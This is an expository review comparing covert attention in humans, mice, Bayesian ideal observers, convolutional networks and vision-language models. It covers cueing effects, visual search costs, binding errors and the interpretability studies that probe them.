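Suppose an observer has to say whether a noisy image contains a tilted line. The line appears on half the trials, on the left or the right, and a box marks one of the two sides. When the line appears, it is inside the box 80% of the time. So the line is inside the box on 40% of all trials, on the other side on 10%, and absent on 50%.

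A Bayesian ideal observer is a procedure that makes the best possible use of the image, given these probabilities. For each place it computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the image at that place would be with a target there than without one. A ratio of 3 is evidence for a target, and a ratio of 0.5 is evidence against. The observer then needs one ratio for the whole display. If a target is present, it is at the cued place with probability 0.8 and at the other with probability 0.2. Provided the noise at the two places is independent, the combined ratio is

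L = 0.8 × L(cued) + 0.2 × L(uncued)

Let the ratio be 3 where the target is and 0.5 at the other place.

| Cue | Combined ratio | Probability that a target is present |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 71% |
| Uninformative | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 | 64% |
| Invalid | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 | 50% |

Compared with neutral cues, valid cues help the ideal observer and invalid cues hinder it, as Posner found in people. But the ratio at the target is 3 in every row, so the cue has changed only how much each place counts in the decision, not sensory processing. *Computational models of the Posner simple and choice reaction time tasks* extends the idea to speed, and explains slower responses after invalid cues by the higher prior probability at the cued place.

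The same arithmetic produces a set-size effect. Without a cue, the combined ratio is the average of the ratios for all the items. If the target's ratio is 3 and each distractor's is 0.5, the average is 1.75 for two items, 1.13 for four and 0.81 for eight. Targets become harder to detect as the display grows, even though the observer processes every item equally well.

Whether this counts as attention depends on which part of the concept matters most. The observer gives evidence inside the box four times the weight of evidence outside it, which is a kind of priority. But no resource is scarce, and a larger capacity would not help the observer.

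### Networks with no attention mechanism

An ideal observer must be given the probabilities. In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024) asked whether a network would learn to use them from images alone. A convolutional network applies small learned filters across an image, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Theirs had three convolutional layers followed by two dense layers, in which a unit can receive input from the whole image. The network had no attention mechanism, no feedback from later layers to earlier ones and no imposed limit on resources. Training adjusted the weights only to make its answers about the target more accurate.

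They used Posner's cueing task, visual search with different set sizes, and contextual cueing, in which some arrangements of distractors recur and predict where the target will be. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports a human comparison group of eighteen observers for each task.

The network showed the same effects as people in all three tasks. It detected targets more accurately when they appeared at cued locations or in familiar arrangements, and less accurately when there were more distractors. These effects were about as large as the ideal observer's, though across the tasks the network matched people better than the ideal observer did. They also appeared with other training schemes, with cues at the centre of the image instead of at the target's location, and in tasks where the network had to identify the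 target. The network could also use versions of the cue it had not seen in training.

The cueing effect is usually explained by a shortage of processing resources. If that were the cause, the effect should be larger in a smaller network. Srivastava and colleagues reduced the size of the network, and the effect did not change.

Visual search results from the same laboratory are consistent with this. *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention* (Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein, 2024) compared six models of search. Two convolutional networks had set-size effects similar to those of models with unlimited capacity and smaller than those of models with a capacity limit. So the size of a set-size effect may help show whether capacity is limited, even though the presence of an effect does not.

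Fish, bees and fruit flies also show cueing or context effects, even though they have no neocortex. Srivastava and colleagues think their network may explain how. The animal results could mean either that attention is simpler and more widespread than psychologists supposed, or that the cueing effect is a poor test for it.

### What the units do

The 2024 results did not show how the network produced its cueing effect. It might have learned something like the ideal observer's weighted sum, or it might have learned to boost the signal at the cued location, which is closer to what physiologists mean by attention. Either would improve accuracy after a valid cue.

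Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2025), in *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, trained ten networks on the task with the 80% valid box and characterised every unit in them, about 180,000 per network and 1.8 million in all. They used a method from physiology, presenting probe images with and without the target and the box at each location and recording how each unit's response differed.

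In the early layers, units responded to one part of the image and to either the target or the box. Few units there responded to both, and such units were most common in the first dense layer. The box's influence on responses to the target grew with depth, as the influence of attention does along the brain's visual pathway. The ideal observer has similar stages, in which it first evaluates each place and then weights and adds the results, but the network moved between them more gradually.

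Some units behaved like known attention-sensitive neurons, responding more strongly to a target when the box surrounded it. Others had properties that studies of attention had not reported.

| Type of unit | How it responds | Found in mice? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-excitatory | More when the cue is present | Yes, already known |
| Cue-inhibitory | Less when the cue is present | Yes |
| Location-summation | To cues and targets at either place | Yes |
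| Location-opponent | Up for cue and target at one place, down for cue and target at the other | Yes |
| Mixed | Summation for the target, opponency for the cue | No |

Srivastava and colleagues identified four ways in which the cue affected the network's sensitivity to the target. One was a weighted sum across places, much like the ideal observer's. The other three, which have no counterpart in the ideal observer, were opponency between places, a combination of summation and opponency, and an effect of the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero when its total input is negative.

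Suppose a target gives a rectifying unit an input of −0.5 and a distractor gives it −1.5. Both outputs are zero, so later layers receive the same value for both. If the box adds 1 to each input, the target produces 0.5 and the distractor still produces 0, so a constant shift is enough to make the unit separate targets from distractors. Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, found this effect in the last convolutional layer, before the network combines information from the two places. Some of the network's cueing effect therefore seems to come from better local evidence, which no one could have learned from its hit rates.

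Internal measurements need interpretation as well. Srivastava and Eckstein's conference abstract lists two mechanisms by which the cue changes sensitivity, the thesis lists three, and the 2025 paper lists four. The later lists mainly split up what the abstract called integration across places, so how many mechanisms a network has depends partly on how finely the researcher divides them.

Tuning is also only a correlation, so a unit might respond to the box and the target together without contributing to the network's answer. A causal test would be to silence all the location-opponent units and measure how much the cueing effect shrinks. This would be easy in these networks and would give a much better idea of which of the four mechanisms the effect depends on.

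### The mouse recordings

Srivastava and colleagues then looked for their new unit types in the mouse brain by reanalysing recordings of 311 neurons from *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022). The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps select locations in the visual scene, and each half mainly represents the opposite side. The mice ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. A striped patch appeared on one side as a cue, a second patch then appeared on the other side, and on half the trials the cued patch later tilted. A mouse that licked in time received a drink.

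The reanalysis found cue-inhibitory, location-summation and location-opponent neurons, but not the mixed type. Fernandez (2025), in *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types*, suggests that brains may have biological constraints that the networks lack. The missing type is also useful evidence, because a search with enough categories and enough noisy neurons might find a few examples of anything, and this one found no mixed neurons.

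The discovery of location-opponent neurons may be less significant than it appears. In the original report, a cue excited most neurons when it appeared on the side they represent and briefly inhibited them when it appeared on the other side. A tilt had similar effects. Wang, Herman and Krauzlis suggest that the brief inhibition could come from connections between the two halves of the colliculus. If so, the mouse neurons and the network units produce the same response pattern in different ways, and inferring a shared mechanism from matching internal responses has the same problem as inferring one from matching outputs.

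The tasks differ too. The network received the box and the target in a single image, whereas the mice saw the cue first, and their neurons' extra activity built up while the two patches were still identical. Only the cued patch ever tilted, so the mouse task had no invalid trials to compare with the network's.

The original recordings give the weighting account some independent support. Wang, Herman and Krauzlis compared cued trials with trials that had no cue. The cue raised the median spike count by about 0.27 when the patch tilted and by about 0.22 when it did not. A similar rise in both cases does not make the two easier to distinguish from a neuron's spike count. The researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen tilt trial produced more spikes than a randomly chosen trial without a tilt, where 0.5 is chance. The median was 0.58 with the cue and 0.56 without it, but the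 difference was not reliable.

The cue did help when Wang, Herman and Krauzlis compared a tilt on a neuron's own side with a tilt on the other side, raising the median from 0.58 to 0.63. They recorded from one half of the colliculus at a time, so this comparison is only a substitute for recording both at once. Still, the result looks more like a change in how much weight each location gets than like sharper vision at one of them, and they note its resemblance to models that weight sensory evidence. They contrast it with visual cortex, where attention seems to improve the local signal.

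Wang, Quaia and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, later tested how much of this activity depends on training. In *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, they showed the same sequence of patches to three groups of mice. The first group got its drinks before the patches appeared, so the patches meant nothing. The second got drinks after the tilt, and the third had to detect the tilt to earn a drink. In the deep layers, 11.4% of neurons were reliably more active for a cue on their own side in untrained sessions, 17.0% in intermediate sessions and 23.3% in expert sessions.

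This fits the idea that cueing effects come from learned associations, at least in mice, but doesn't establish it, because a mouse with a general attention mechanism would also have to learn where to direct it. The study gives less support to the idea of cue-inhibitory neurons. By this measure, 4.6% of deep neurons were reliably less active for a cue on their own side in untrained sessions and 4.3% in expert ones, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. If learning created such neurons, they should have become more common. Srivastava and colleagues may have used a different criterion, so the two results need not conflict.

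### The response-cue objection

Chapman and Denison wrote a commentary on the 2025 study for the journal that published it. They accept that the network has a cueing effect and that its units explain the effect. But they question how much human attention works this way, and give two reasons.

The first is flexibility. Targets usually appeared with boxes in training, so the network developed units for that combination. An invalid cue hurts performance because those units no longer respond as they did in training. People don't need training on each combination. They can attend to a place without knowing what will appear there, or follow an instruction they heard earlier.

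The second reason is that the network has no processing bottleneck. The evidence comes from people, whose cueing effect remains even with a response cue, the second, always correct cue that tells them which place to report. In the example above, an ideal observer would use only the ratio at the place the response cue indicated. That ratio is 3 whether the first cue was valid or invalid, so the ideal observer would show no cueing effect. People's evidence must therefore have been better at the place the first cue indicated, perhaps with a ratio of 4 there and 2 elsewhere, because they either saw or retained it better.

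Encoding the first cue would not help a network trained with response cues, so the network should behave like the ideal observer. Chapman and Denison report that Srivastava and colleagues expect the same. The two sides agree on the most important prediction, but training the network to check it would still be worthwhile.

Response cues are valuable because the ordinary detection task can't separate better evidence from a greater willingness to report a target. When there is no target, the cue is neither valid nor invalid, so the experimenter has two hit rates but only one false-alarm rate. The experimenter can't tell from these whether the subject was more sensitive at the cued place or just needed less evidence there. *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* modelled human choices with a separate sensitivity and decision criterion for each place, and found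 that the two components could vary separately. An ordinary human cueing effect is therefore probably a mixture of both.

The response cue is a behavioural test, and it may be the best evidence that the network and people differ. This is a problem for the view that only internal measurements can settle such questions. However, the 2025 study could show what the network is doing instead, which a response cue cannot.

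Chapman and Denison attribute the network's improvement largely to better decisions about whether a target was present, not to changes in how the network represented the image. The internal results complicate this claim, because the rectifying effect in the last convolutional layer appears to be a change in representation. Researchers could test how much this matters by training a simple classifier on that layer's activity at one location and comparing its accuracy with and without the box. If accuracy is higher with the box, the network has some local enhancement despite having no bottleneck.

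Eckstein's laboratory draws a broader conclusion than Chapman and Denison do. In UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025), the laboratory argues that most theories assume an attentional "homunculus", an internal module that directs attention from place to place. The network behaves as if it had one, but has only learned to detect targets well. Eckstein says in Fernandez's *AI learns to pay covert attention* (2024) that the behavioural signatures reflect an organism doing its best to find the target, rather than limits on the brain's resources.

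The evidence supports this claim well for the standard signatures, but the claim goes too far if applied to human attention in general, because the response-cue results are hard to explain without some limit. The laboratory acknowledges that much remains to be assessed before anyone can say whether this simple form of attention accounts for all the human forms. Chapman and Denison also concede that learned associations may explain neural responses in heavily trained animals, and perhaps some human effects, such as contextual cueing, that psychologists have usually attributed to shifts of attention.

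### A network with attention built in

An obvious experiment, given this objection, is to build a network with the kind of mechanism that Srivastava and colleagues left out. Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) built such a network for other reasons in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*. One pathway extracts features from the image. A second runs in the opposite direction and produces an attention map for each layer. On the next pass, these maps multiply the features by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. The maps are flat on the first pass, so attention has no effect until the second.

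A single network learned seven tasks with images of handwritten digits, and an extra input indicated which task to do. In some tasks, training also supplied the correct attention map, while in others the network received only the correct label and had to learn where to attend.

| Task | Correct map supplied in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: identify a digit between moving layers of noise | No | 99% of digits correct |
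| Orienting: identify the digit where a dot appeared earlier | Yes | 99% of digits correct |
| Orienting: identify the digit an arrow points to | No | 99% of digits correct |
| Search: locate a digit named in a prompt | Yes | 83% map accuracy (chance is 50%) |

In the arrow task, the network's map first covered the arrow and then moved to the digit it pointed to, though nothing in that task's training specified a map for either.

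This network has much of the flexibility that Chapman and Denison found missing. It can use a cue that has already vanished, prioritise a place before anything appears there, and search for a different digit on each trial with the same weights. In further experiments, the prompt could specify colour or texture. However, the network's training had included every kind of instruction. Someone waiting for a hired car has probably never practised looking for that car, though she has looked for things by colour all her life. A fairer test would train the network to search for some combinations of colour and shape, then test it on a new combination.

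The results on the bottleneck are more mixed. Salehi and colleagues trained smaller versions of the network on three cueing experiments. In one, a striped patch of varying contrast appeared in one of eight places after a cue. The network needed a contrast of 0.21 to reach the halfway point of its performance curve when the patch was at the cued place, and 0.25 when it was elsewhere. They describe the patch's position as independent of the cue's. An ideal observer would therefore give all eight places equal weight and show no cueing effect, so the statistics of the task cannot explain the network's cueing effect.

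Training probably explains this. During the two frames that contained the cue, training compared the network's attention map with a correct map, which presumably marked the cue. The network had to attend to the cue whether or not it was useful, and the map then multiplied the features in the next frame. People are also drawn to sudden flashes that predict nothing, and the network reproduces this effect because its designers built in the multiplication and trained it to attend to flashes.

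In another experiment, the network had to detect a change in a patch's orientation. With two patches, its detection threshold was 8.2° after a valid cue, 8.8° after a neutral one and 10.1° after an invalid one. Salehi and colleagues compare the effect of the invalid cue to inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something conspicuous. A 1.3° rise over the neutral threshold is a much milder impairment. The cue was also valid 50% of the time in training, while a random guess among eight places would have been right 12.5% of the time. Weighting by probability could therefore explain the cue's effect, as well as the rise in the threshold from 7.9° with no distractors to 10.0° with seven.

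None of the three experiments included a response cue, and it is not clear that the network would still show a cueing effect if one made the place to report certain. The noise was in the images, so multiplying the features at one place multiplies the noise there along with the target. That gives the cued place more weight relative to the others, but it need not improve the evidence there. In a brain, neurons add noise of their own at later stages, and amplifying a signal beforehand makes that noise matter less. A network with gain and no internal noise might therefore only be applying a version of the ideal observer's weighting, which would have no effect once the place to report is certain.

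Measurements inside the network resemble those from monkeys. When the network had to trace one of two curves, the typical first-layer unit was about 2.5 times as active when its curve was the target as when it was the distractor. In a later layer, attention made units' tuning curves taller without changing their width or preferred orientation, as it does in area V4. These similarities are less impressive than they would be in Srivastava's network, because Salehi and colleagues built multiplication into the design. Finding multiplicative effects therefore mainly confirms that training made use of it.

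### Cues in words

Following a spoken instruction seems to require the flexibility that a learned association between a box and a line lacks. Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026), in *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*, replaced the box with phrases such as "Focus on the left". A convolutional network processed the image, a pretrained language model with fixed weights converted the phrase into a list of numbers, and further layers combined the two to decide whether a target was present. The model was trained on hundreds of phrases that referred to the four possible locations by ordinary words, compass points or clock positions. The cue was 80% valid.

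Eleven people did 300 trials each. Their hit rate was 35 percentage points higher after valid cues than after invalid ones, compared with an average difference of 22 points for ten trained networks. The gap between people and networks was not statistically significant, but with so few people that is weak evidence that the effects are equally large. Skaza and colleagues' conference abstract describes an earlier version with two places, in which the effects were almost identical, at 10.2 and 9.8 points. Both people and networks also responded more to direct phrases than to negative ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock".

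The networks could use cues that never appeared in training. Skaza and colleagues tried words such as "zenith" and "apex" for the top and "valley" and "root" for the bottom, and compared hit rates for targets in the two places. This answers part of the flexibility objection, because it shows that a system that learns associations can follow an instruction it was not trained on. But that ability comes mostly from the language model, which has already learned from text that "zenith" and "top" have related meanings, so the rest of the network only needs associations with four places. The experiment did not require the network to prioritise a new place or a new property.

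The design of this network also settles whether the cue alters early visual processing, which behaviour alone could not. The network combines the phrase with the image only after the convolutional layers have finished, and no connections lead back to those layers, so the cue cannot affect them, however much it changes the answers. In the three layers after that point, the average size of the cue's effect on how well units separated targets from distractors grew from 0.046 to 0.067 and then 0.081. A behavioural effect of roughly human size can therefore arise entirely after the convolutional layers.

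The human effect was larger with four places. Skaza and colleagues suggest that people behaved as if the cue were more than 90% valid, while the networks weighted the evidence more nearly as they should. With the ratios used earlier, an observer with the correct weights has a combined ratio of 2.5 after a valid cue and 0.67 after an invalid one. An observer who believes the cue is 95% valid has ratios of 2.88 and 0.54, so the same evidence produces a larger gap. But people who weighted the places correctly and took in less information from the uncued ones would also show a larger gap. A response cue could distinguish these explanations. Once people know which place to report, misplaced trust in the first cue should stop mattering, but information they never took in would still be missing.

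## Do search costs in vision-language models show human-like attention?

Searching for a red square among red circles and blue squares is an example of conjunction search, which tends to get harder for people as more items are added to the display. It also tends to get harder for vision-language models, the networks behind chatbots that accept pictures. This similarity is weaker evidence of attention than it looks, because people and networks differ in how they use colour to narrow a search and in what they do when the target is missing. Some of the networks' difficulty with fuller displays may also come from how they receive an image or write an answer.

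### Substitutes for reaction time

Researchers measure people's search slopes in milliseconds per item, but a network that answers at once has no equivalent. One substitute is accuracy at each set size. Using it assumes that errors come from the search, rather than from items too small to make out or a habit of giving one particular answer when unsure. Accuracy also can't show search costs in a network that gets everything right.

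The other substitute is the number of reasoning tokens that many recent networks write before answering. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used it in place of reaction time, assuming that a network writes more when the search needs more work. This assumption has some support outside vision. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) summarises an earlier study of seven reasoning tasks that found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between token counts and people's response times. Long questions could inflate such correlations because they take longer to read, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a clear relationship for the network GPT-OSS-120B after controlling for length.

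*Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that token counts correlated with maze difficulty only when the mazes resembled those in the network's training. A network might therefore write more about a crowded display because such displays are unusual, whether or not it is searching.

Three studies provide most of the evidence on search. Burden and colleagues measured accuracy, and Wick used both measures. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on 6,300 images that they also showed to people.

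| | Burden and colleagues | Wick | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main networks | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 27B |
| Question | Which quarter of the image holds the target? | Is the target there? | Is the target there? |
| Size of display | Up to 99 distractors | 4 to 32 items | 4 to 256 items |
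| Reasoning before the answer | No | In some networks | No |
| Human comparison | 90 people, brief displays | 75,910 existing trials from 9 or 10 people | 1,250 people, no fixed time limit |

### Feature and conjunction search

All three studies found that networks easily find an item with a unique colour. GPT-4o located a digit of a different colour on 85% of trials, and its accuracy did not decline as the number of distractors rose to 99. Zhang and colleagues' networks made errors on fewer than 5% of such trials at every set size, and all of Wick's networks always found a red T among black Ts.

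Conjunction search was harder than feature search. Wick asked the models to look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, where guessing would give 50%. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time, so the loss of accuracy is mostly a limitation of older or smaller networks. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 still used about 5 more reasoning tokens for each extra letter, compared with at most 0.5 in feature search. Across 16 combinations of search type, set size and target presence, its token counts had a correlation of 0.73 with human reaction times.

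For Claude Opus 4.8 the correlation was only 0.21. Wick ran it in a mode where the network sets how much it reasons, and it typically wrote about five tokens. Its nearly flat curve therefore shows only that its processing left little trace in the text, not that it searched the whole display at once.

Zhang and colleagues report an even higher correlation of 0.91 between the networks' error rates and people's response times, across nine kinds of search in two and three dimensions. They acknowledge that the correlation could reflect the displays more than any shared mechanism. Telling a solid yellow square from a textured yellow one is hard for almost any observer, so networks and people could search in very different ways and still produce a high correlation.

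A better test is whether people and networks respond the same way to a change that should help only one kind of searcher. Zhang and colleagues used a yellow square as the target. In one conjunction search, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, and another search added blue circles. The table covers displays of 128 items, including the target.

| Distractors | Yellow items, including the target | Easier for |
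|---|---|---|
| 64 yellow circles, 63 blue squares | 65 | Networks |
| 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares, 42 blue circles | 43 | People |

Someone who ignores everything blue has a third fewer items to check in the second display. This display was easier for people, which suggests that they used colour to narrow the search, but it was harder for the networks.

Burden and colleagues' results are similar, though the paper does not point this out. People were right 64% of the time when they had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour (or a 5 among 2s), and 69% when they could also use colour, for instance to find a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 56% to about 41% (averaging its published scores over the four quarters). The prompts for the two searches were worded differently, so this comparison is less well controlled.

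GPT-5.5 may be able to filter by colour. When no target was present, it wrote 2.9 more tokens for each added letter in the search with red and black letters, but 12.5 more when all the letters were black and it had to rule out a T among Ls. But when the target was present, the slopes were similar, at 5.0 and 3.8. Perhaps networks can filter by colour only if they reason before answering. Running a reasoning network on Zhang and colleagues' two displays would test this.

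### Search asymmetry

People find a tilted bar among vertical bars faster than they find a vertical bar among tilted ones. Psychologists value such asymmetries because both searches use the same two kinds of item, so the difference in speed must come from how the observer represents them.

Wick found an asymmetry in both networks it tested, but it differed from the human one. The hardest displays contained only vertical bars, and the models were asked whether there was a tilted one. People should find this easy, because a tilted bar would stand out. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly but wrote a median of 241 tokens for these displays, compared with 69 in the opposite case. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote almost nothing and often reported a tilted bar that wasn't there. It was right on 51 of 100 such displays, compared with 96 of 100 in the opposite case.

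The question's wording could explain the result, since one version asked about a "tilted" bar and the other about a "vertical" one. Wick acknowledges this problem. Asking in both cases whether all the bars have the same orientation would remove it.

Burden and colleagues found a more human-like asymmetry with shaded discs that look like spheres lit from one side. They used the same prompt for every lighting direction, so wording can't explain the result. GPT-4o found the odd sphere 73% of the time when it was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above, compared with 91% and 81% for people. Light usually comes from above, which makes a sphere lit from below more surprising, and the network may have learned this from photographs. But accuracy did not fall steadily with set size in people or in GPT-4o's bottom-lit condition, so the asymmetry is in how well they detect the target, not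 in how much each extra item lowers accuracy.

### When the target is missing

In Wick's human data, each extra item in conjunction search added 25.7 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present, which is the usual pattern. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse in the search with red and black letters, using 2.9 more tokens per extra letter when the target was absent and 5.0 more when it was present. Wick suggests that the networks may not scan the display at all, or that they use words to confirm a target after finding it.

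The reversal does not hold in Wick's own search for a black T among black Ls. As in humans, the slope was steeper without a target (12.5 tokens per letter) than with one (3.8), and the ratio was close to the human one. GPT-5.5 may check letters one by one only when colour doesn't help. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the reversal as a general property of networks.

Zhang and colleagues liken their results on absent targets to Wick's reversal, but the networks in the two studies made different errors. In the letter searches, Wick's networks almost never reported a target that was absent. Half the displays contained a target, so GPT-4o's score of 50% with 32 letters means that it answered "no" nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues' networks had the opposite tendency when searching for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. On the largest displays, they reported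 a target in more than half of the displays without one, but missed at most 9% of the targets that were present. In a three-dimensional search that also involved texture, however, they rarely reported an absent target and missed up to 79% of those present.

The networks therefore seem to give a default answer that depends on the display when a search is hard. People in the same study became slower and more accurate on absent trials, which a network restricted to a single-digit answer cannot do.

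### Why shared features might interfere

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, proposed that conjunction search is hard for networks because of the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) distinguishes knowing which features are in a scene from knowing which objects are in it. For example, "red, blue, square, circle" describes both a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle.

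If a network represents a scene by adding up separate codes for each colour and shape in it, a red square and a green circle produce the same total as a green square and a red circle. A separate code for each combination would prevent the confusion, but the network could not then apply what it learned about red squares to red circles. Campbell and colleagues argue that networks make binding errors because they reuse the same codes across objects, which also helps them cope with new combinations. People face the same difficulty, and Treisman and Gelade's theory holds that they solve it by attending to one object at a time.

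To test the idea, Campbell and colleagues counted sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a set, and could lead an observer to report a yellow X. GPT-4o and three other networks had to describe every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. The networks made the most errors in scenes with the most of these sets, and they also made more errors when there were more objects.

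This measure helps explain why adding blue circles worsened the performance of Zhang and colleagues' networks. A yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form one of these sets, and the combination they suggest is a yellow square, which was the target. The networks did report too many yellow squares in these displays. Counting the distractors that share a feature with the target would predict the opposite result, since all 127 share one when there are no blue circles, but only 85 do when there are. The measure doesn't explain why the networks also reported many targets that weren't there in displays with only yellow circles and blue squares, which contain no such set.

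Results from counting tasks also fit the binding account, but they have another possible explanation. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025), networks counted overlapping shapes more accurately when each shape had its own colour. The binding account can explain this because different colours reduce the overlap between codes. Budny and colleagues explain it by the fact that different colours also let a network name each shape in its written answer. They think networks can go through items one by one in text but not in the image itself.

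### Inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for overlapping codes directly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small, publicly available network. They showed it one letter at a time, using four letter shapes, four colours and 81 positions, and averaged its internal code across positions for each of the 16 combinations of shape and colour. If the network reuses codes, its code for a red L should be moderately similar to its codes for a red T and a green L, but if every combination has its own code, the code for a red L should resemble only those for other red Ls.

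The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern for reused codes and at 0.63 with the pattern for separate ones. If letters that share one feature have a similarity of one half, the two ideal patterns correlate with each other at 0.63, so a network that only reused codes would produce the second figure too. That figure is therefore not evidence that the network also uses separate codes. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 also matched the pattern for reused codes better than the pattern for separate ones, though less closely than this network did.

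Haputhanthri and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B search displays with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape, and a third shared neither. Transformer attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. They conclude that interference from these distractors causes the binding errors.

This analysis supports overlapping codes well, but the causal conclusion is less secure. A person looking for a green T would also do well to check green things and Ts first, so weight on similar distractors may be a sign of useful guidance. The researchers averaged the weights over displays without comparing correct and incorrect answers. If interference causes the errors, the weight on similar distractors should be greater on displays the network gets wrong. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell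 and Webb, 2025) supports the binding account more directly, by tracing binding errors to failures in the internal spatial labels that networks use to tie features to objects.

### Training the network to point

The proposed remedy is to make the network go through the objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour, stopping when it reached the target, and another to answer immediately. They trained both on 2,000 displays with at most one target, and both became almost perfect at finding a single target.

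The researchers then tested displays with up to 50 copies of the target. Extra copies should make the search easier, but only the pointing version continued to do well. The version that answered immediately had apparently learned a shortcut, perhaps looking for an item that appears only once. Pointing also directed much less of the transformer's attention to distractors and more to the target.

Haputhanthri and colleagues compared several written formats in a counting task. The network did best when it wrote each object's coordinates immediately before describing it, and worse when it listed every shape and colour but replaced the coordinates with dots. This suggests that choosing a location helps the network bind the features there.

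They also intervened on the internal states of Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point. When they replaced the transformer attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the network became more likely to write the other object's coordinates. The effect came mostly from a few heads in one layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cutting off a few similar heads from the image greatly reduced accuracy, while cutting off randomly chosen heads had little effect.

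This is the best evidence so far that a vision-language model can select one object at a time, because changing the internal state changed which object the network reported. These heads fit the definition of an attention-like representation. But the networks had learned to name locations one after another, so the result shows that a network can select objects serially, but doesn't establish that GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 searches this way.

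A training format such as pointing can also easily produce a human-looking slope. A network that lists items in a fixed order and stops at the target will list, on average, 25.5 of 50 items when the target is present and all 50 when it is absent. The instruction to stop produces this difference, which is close to the classic two-to-one ratio.

### Other explanations for the costs

Image resolution is the most obvious alternative explanation to binding. A network splits an image into patches and converts them into visual tokens, and a small item may cover only one or two patches. This process preserves colour better than shape, so conjunction search could be harder simply because it depends on shape.

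Wick tested this by blurring the crowded displays. Mild blurring did not increase the number of tokens that GPT-5.5 wrote, and accuracy stayed high even when the letters were smears a few pixels wide, so lack of detail is unlikely to explain the extra tokens. But blurring does not change the number of visual tokens per letter, which can matter by itself. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, found that spreading the same pixels over a finer grid, without adding detail, sometimes let networks answer questions they had failed before. To control for the effect of a second look, they also enlarged a random region of the same size, which did not help.

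Zhang and colleagues' search for shape alone is a better control. Finding a yellow square among yellow circles requires the network to distinguish the same shapes at the same size, but not to combine shape with colour. The networks were highly accurate in flat displays, even large ones, so they could evidently distinguish the shapes. Resolution may still contribute to errors in the three-dimensional displays, where errors in shape search rose with set size.

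*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) distinguishes the number of visual tokens an object covers from the amount the network must search and report at once. An experimenter could vary the two independently by enlarging a display without changing the number of items, or by dividing it into parts without enlarging them. If only enlargement helped, the problem would be resolution, but if division also helped, the number of competing items would matter too.

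Patch boundaries are another possible source of error. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) reports that networks get much worse at counting cells in a coloured grid when cell edges line up with patch edges. Burden and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues placed items at random, so chance alignments should affect all their conditions and are unlikely to produce the whole difference between feature and conjunction search. None of the three studies tested this directly. Shifting the entire display by a few pixels would test it, because the patch boundaries would fall in different places while the search stayed the same for a person.

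A habit of listing items in text could explain the token counts. Five tokens are roughly enough to name a letter and its colour, so GPT-5.5's slope in conjunction search is about what we would expect if it briefly described each letter. Reading its reasoning on each trial would help settle this. Listing might also have affected Campbell and colleagues' accuracy results, because their prompts told the networks to describe every shape first, and longer lists give more chances for mistakes. Listing can't explain the errors of Zhang and colleagues' networks, which had to answer with a single 0 or 1.

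Telling a model to work step by step does not remove the difficulty either. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) found that such a prompt helped GPT-4o less than drawing three horizontal lines across the image and telling it to scan the rows in order. The lines add no detail to the items, so they do not help by improving resolution.

Izadi and colleagues also used a score that penalises response bias, the harmonic mean of accuracy with the target present (p) and absent (a), or 2pa/(p + a). A network that always answers "absent" is right half the time but scores zero. Llama 4 scored zero on every set of flat displays without the lines. The lines raised GPT-4o's average from 0.48 to 0.73, so the improvement was not just a shift towards one answer.

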